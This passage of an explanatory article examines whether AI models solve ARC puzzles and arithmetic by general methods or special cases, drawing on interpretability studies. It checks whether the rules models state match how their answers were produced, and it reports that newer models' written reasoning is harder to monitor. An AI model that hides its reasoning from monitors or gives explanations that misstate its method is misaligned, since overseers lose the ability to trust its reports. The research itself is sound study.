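| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People produced the correct grid 73% of the time, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people but found the intended rule less often.

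o3 also got the new grid right more often when it gave an intended rule. The study's percentages imply that its grid was right for about 96% of the text puzzles where it gave an intended rule, and for about 55% of those where it gave an unintended one. Harder puzzles may have caused both the unintended rules and the wrong grids, but the difference is what one would expect if unintended rules often fail on new cases.

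On images, by contrast, the scores understated how often models found the intended rule. Gemini found it four times as often as it produced the correct grid. Many of its mistakes, such as getting the size of the grid wrong, looked like errors in reading the image. Strict marking also counted some correct answers as wrong. When Beger and colleagues accepted grids in the wrong format, Claude's score on text puzzles without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%.

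### How far the comparison with people holds

The sorting required judgement. Four raters independently classified 192 of the rules, and pairs of raters agreed on an average of 84.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. That is high enough to trust a large difference between groups, but not every individual label.

The human data have larger gaps. The 2023 study collected no rules for incorrect grids, and Beger and colleagues could not classify 18.8% of the rules for correct grids. Leaving out the unclassified rules raises the human figure from 7.3% to 8.9%. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26.1%, almost the same as o3's. This is unlikely, but the true difference between humans and o3 could be well below 20 points.

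People also saw only images, so they could not use the colour numbers as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues accept that people might take the same shortcuts if given the puzzles as numbers, which nobody has tested. They reply that earlier claims about human-like abstraction in AI models relied on scores from this number format.

An individual rule also doesn't show that a model has a fixed strategy. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the puzzles three times. The overall rates hardly changed, but each model's rule fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

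A more basic difficulty is that "unintended" covers very different kinds of rule. For one puzzle, o3 described a separate case for each example, which is close to a lookup table. Another puzzle required cutting one copy out of a repeating pattern. o3 looked for the shortest stretch of each row that produces the whole row when repeated, then did the same from top to bottom. This rule comes close to defining a repeating pattern and should work on many patterns that were not in the examples, although Beger and colleagues say it bears no relation to the intended concept. The 27% therefore measures how often o3 departed from human concepts, not how often it special-cased the puzzles.

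### Replacing the usual number code

Beger and colleagues noticed that many unintended rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours, such as which was larger. To find out whether models depended on this code, they replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both versions of the public ARC puzzles, in two runs:

| Test | Numbers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
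| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

Beger and colleagues, who describe their experiment as preliminary, conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the number code through training on ARC puzzles. This would fit with Gemini 3 Deep Think's knowledge of the colour code, but symbols may also be harder for a model to work with, because grids of punctuation marks are less common in ordinary data than grids of numbers. Shuffling the digits so that 3 no longer stands for green would be a better test, because it would change the code but keep the numbers.

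### Whether the stated rule was the one used

A model could produce a grid by one method and describe a different method, so Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid, correct or incorrect, followed from the rule the model gave with it. It did in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, depending on the model and the format.

This shows that the rules were not careless or irrelevant, but not that they produced the grids. A programmer could write in a comment that the list version of `is_prime` tries every possible divisor. The comment would be false, even though the function's output would be consistent with it on all five test numbers.

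Many of the rules are odd, which is some evidence that the model actually used them to produce its answers. A model making up an explanation afterwards would be unlikely to choose the order of the colour numbers over "remove the top and bottom objects". When a model states the intended rule, it is harder to tell whether it used that rule, because an explanation made up to match expectations would be the same.

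Written explanations may also be less informative for newer models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as a model becomes more capable, more of its thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

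### Three ways to add two numbers

The other approach is to look for the method inside the model. Addition shows what a researcher might find there. A system could get 36 + 59 = 95 in any of these ways:

- *A table* has 95 stored under "36 + 59". For all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 it needs 10,000 entries, and it cannot add 100.
- *An algorithm* is a fixed procedure for every case. At school, people learn to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry 1, and add it to 3 and 5. This works for numbers of any length.
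- *A collection of partial rules* narrows down the answer. One rule might be that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and another that this sum is somewhere in the nineties. Only 95 fits both.

Reasoning can rely on memorised facts. The school method of addition, for example, uses a memorised table of single-digit sums, so finding stored facts inside a model does not by itself show that it special-cases addition.

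### A network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the whole method a small network used to calculate its answers. The network's task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network adds by rotation. On a clock with 113 places, moving the hand by 100 places and then by 50 takes it once round and on to place 37. The network represents each number as an angle and combines the two angles using standard formulas for sines and cosines. It then gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

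cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single term would not be reliable, because with k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets 0.998. If all five terms count equally, that answer gets a total of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct one.

To confirm this account, Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the network's signals that corresponded to these five values of k. Performance fell to the level of guessing, whereas removing the other 95% of the components improved performance slightly.

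The researchers also followed the network through training. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs, and it took about 10,000 passes through the data to get nearly 100% of those right. The rotation method formed gradually before the held-out score jumped, while the network still relied on memorised pairs. The jump came when weight decay, the setting that shrinks a model's learned numbers, cleared away the memorised part. The training score was therefore perfect both before and after the network learned a general method, and the held-out score was low for a time even though the method was already present.

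Another network may solve the same task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found different mechanisms when the training settings changed.

Researchers can also overlook a method because they use the wrong tools. Networks that multiply numbers and take the remainder seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies that was hard to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to an analysis suited to addition. An analysis based on exponents makes it clear that the networks multiply by adding exponents. For example, in remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

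### Partial rules in a language model

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something less orderly in Llama3-8B, a general language model. They studied how it completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =", and found that about 200 neurons in each of its later layers were enough to account for most of its correct answers. (A neuron is a single unit of a network, which is more active for some inputs than for others.)

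One of these neurons is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every answer in that range a little more likely. Others respond to features such as whether the first number is even. Each makes 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to simple rules of this kind.

Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On prompts where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. It fell by less on other prompts. They conclude that the model used a "bag of heuristics" and had neither memorised the sums nor learned an algorithm.

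The distinction between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm can be unclear. A number's remainder after division by 7 leaves many possibilities, but its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify exactly one number from 0 to 1,000. Three rules that reliably gave those remainders would therefore form an exact method for finding the number. Nanda's network also combines partial evidence, since each of its five terms scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one.

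Llama3-8B stands out because its rules are unreliable. A neuron for even numbers may respond to most of them but not to 226. Nikankin and colleagues found that the model had rules for the problems it got wrong, but those rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. It is therefore more useful to ask over what range of inputs a model's rules together give the right answer than whether they count as an algorithm.

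The results also depend on which rules the researchers looked for and how the model receives numbers. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the kinds of rule that people can recognise. Llama3-8B receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token, whereas the school method works on separate digits, so a model that receives one digit at a time might add differently.

### Checking for an intermediate step

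Outside arithmetic, researchers can also test whether a model takes a particular step to reach its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first have identified the state as Texas.

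Researchers built a more readable approximation of a model from 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced the features that led to the answer and found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut that skipped Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the ones for California, it answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

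A model that had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin would have had no Texas step to change, so the experiment is good evidence of two-step reasoning in this case. The shortcut shows that memory can also contribute to the same answer. The model's arithmetic seems to be similarly mixed. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours answers ending in 5, one entry in the addition table that schoolchildren memorise.

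### Proofs shorter than checking every input

A convincing explanation of a network can leave out something important. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, which is that understanding a network should make it possible to prove how accurate it is with less work than checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply this standard to an explanation regardless of how they arrived at it.

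Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check them all. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. Each network gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, then copies the numbers with the most weight to its output.

This structure lets a proof skip most inputs. Take the input 5, 40, 12, 23. The network is certain to get it right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right, such as 5, 40, 5, 23 and 12, 40, 12, 23. These keep the largest number and the last one, and use at most one other number. A still shorter proof also uses the fact that the weight depends almost entirely on the size of the number:

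| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how the weights behave | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower. Guaranteed accuracy falls because a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. Some of the short proofs that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

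A lookup table would not meet this standard, because proving that all its entries are correct requires checking each one. Like description length, the standard favors regularity, but it applies to what a network does rather than how many bits it takes to store. A high accuracy guarantee matters as much as a short proof, because a network that always answered 63 would have a very short proof that its accuracy is exactly 6.1%.

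Failing to find a short proof is weak evidence that a network has no general method, because the researchers may not yet understand how the network works. Small unexplained errors are another obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, each simplification introduced only a small error, but they didn't know how the errors would combine and had to assume the worst. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. Their networks had a single layer, and the problem is likely to be worse in networks with many layers.

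### How much of a large model anyone can explain

No one has come close to such a proof for a large language model. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The cases they published were the ones that had worked.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, as they explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

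Cammarata is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues, as a working hypothesis, that it is now possible to understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He found that almost none of the last-layer neurons in an older image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but that ordinary improvements to the design raised the share to at least 99%. Even if he is right, understanding each neuron does not guarantee understanding what they do together. Nikankin and colleagues could label 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B but only partly explain why the model got some sums wrong.

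One intermediate step can be enough to tell a derived answer from a stored one, so someone who suspects special-casing may not need a full account of how the model produced its answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads such steps from a model's middle layers more reliably than earlier versions did, though they present the work as preliminary. A concept that appears in the tool's output may still play no part in the answer. To find out, a tester would have to change the concept, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, and see whether the answer changes too.
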